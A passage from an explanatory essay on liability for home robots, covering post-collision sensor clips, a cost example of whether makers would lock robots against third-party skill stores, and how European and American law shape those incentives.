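A settings log also can't show whether Sam stepped in front of the robot. To capture that, the robot could hold the last 30 seconds of sensor data, continuously overwriting older data, and save a clip only after a collision. This would keep far less of home life than continuous video, although the clip might still show a guest coming out of the shower. A tamper-proof identifier of the kind China plans would reveal less, but it would only establish which robot hit Sam.

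### Does liability lead to too many locks?

A maker that has to pay for every injury may lock a robot even when a change would benefit customers more than it would cost in injuries. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 robots and is considering opening a store for skills made by other developers. The skills would be worth €100 a year to each owner, and the company would keep €20 of that in fees. They would also cause five serious injuries a year at €500,000 each, or €25 per robot. The benefits would be four times the harm, but the company would lose €5 a year per robot if it paid for every injury, so it would not open the store.

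The calculation leaves out injuries to visitors who get no benefit from the skills. Making the developers pay for every injury would be the opposite error if they had no money, because the company would profit from a store whose skills hurt people and would have little reason to check what it sold.

European law gives makers mixed incentives. A maker that approves skills for its store takes on liability for them, so it may approve only its own. It could also leave the robot technically open and approve nothing, which might protect the maker but would leave owners with untested skills. The test for substantial modification has a similar effect, because a maker keeps responsibility for changes it planned for but may pass responsibility for unplanned changes to a business that makes them.

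American law gives makers more reason to add warnings. If a warning helps a company defeat a claim and a lock reduces sales, the company may fill its app with warnings that few owners read. But if courts treat bypassing as foreseeable, a lock that leads owners to disable a safety feature could also count against its maker.

Neither of the new European laws applies yet, so their effect on robots can't be measured. The dispute over Wi-Fi routers suggests that some companies will lock the whole device when that is cheaper than separating the dangerous part. These companies may cite liability to justify locks that also protect their sales, as Sony's copyright claims did.

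The directive lets makers pass on some of the cost. A maker that has compensated Sam can seek the money from the skill's developer under national law, unless the developer is a small company and the maker gave up that right in their contract. The maker could also require developers to carry insurance before it lists their skills. This would make an open store less risky for the maker, but it might exclude the retired engineer who wrote a free skill for people with a tremor.
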